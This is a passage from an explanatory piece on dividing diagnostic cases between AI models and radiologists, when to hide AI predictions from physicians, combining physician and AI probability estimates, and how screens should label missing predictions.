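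Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's output. They calculated the best way to divide cases for one finding, a cloudy area in the lung. If missing it costs less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. If missing it is extremely costly, a radiologist should be involved in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's output.

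A hospital that wants a physician to decide every case can still use this result by hiding the prediction wherever a trial shows that physicians do better without it. In this experiment, that was when the AI was uncertain. But if the hospital hides only uncertain predictions, physicians will learn that a blank means the AI was unsure, which may also affect their decisions. The trial should therefore test the screen exactly as the hospital plans to use it.

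Another option is to ask physicians for their own probability estimate and have software combine it with the AI's. In the radiology data, a formula that did this reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. The experiment didn't test whether radiologists would enter different estimates if they knew about the formula.

The hospital should also hide a prediction that mostly repeats the physician's own suspicion. If a sepsis output is high only because the physician has just ordered antibiotics, the physician may count the same evidence twice, as with the shadow on the X-ray. The hospital should also hide the prediction if the model has no track record on similar patients, or if no plausible value would change the decision. When the law or fairness requires reasons that nobody can give faithfully, the organization shouldn't use the prediction for that decision at all, even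 if nobody sees it.

When the model makes no prediction, the screen should say "No prediction for this patient" and give the reason, such as "too few similar cases". Otherwise, a clinician could take a blank space or missing alert to mean that the patient is at low risk.
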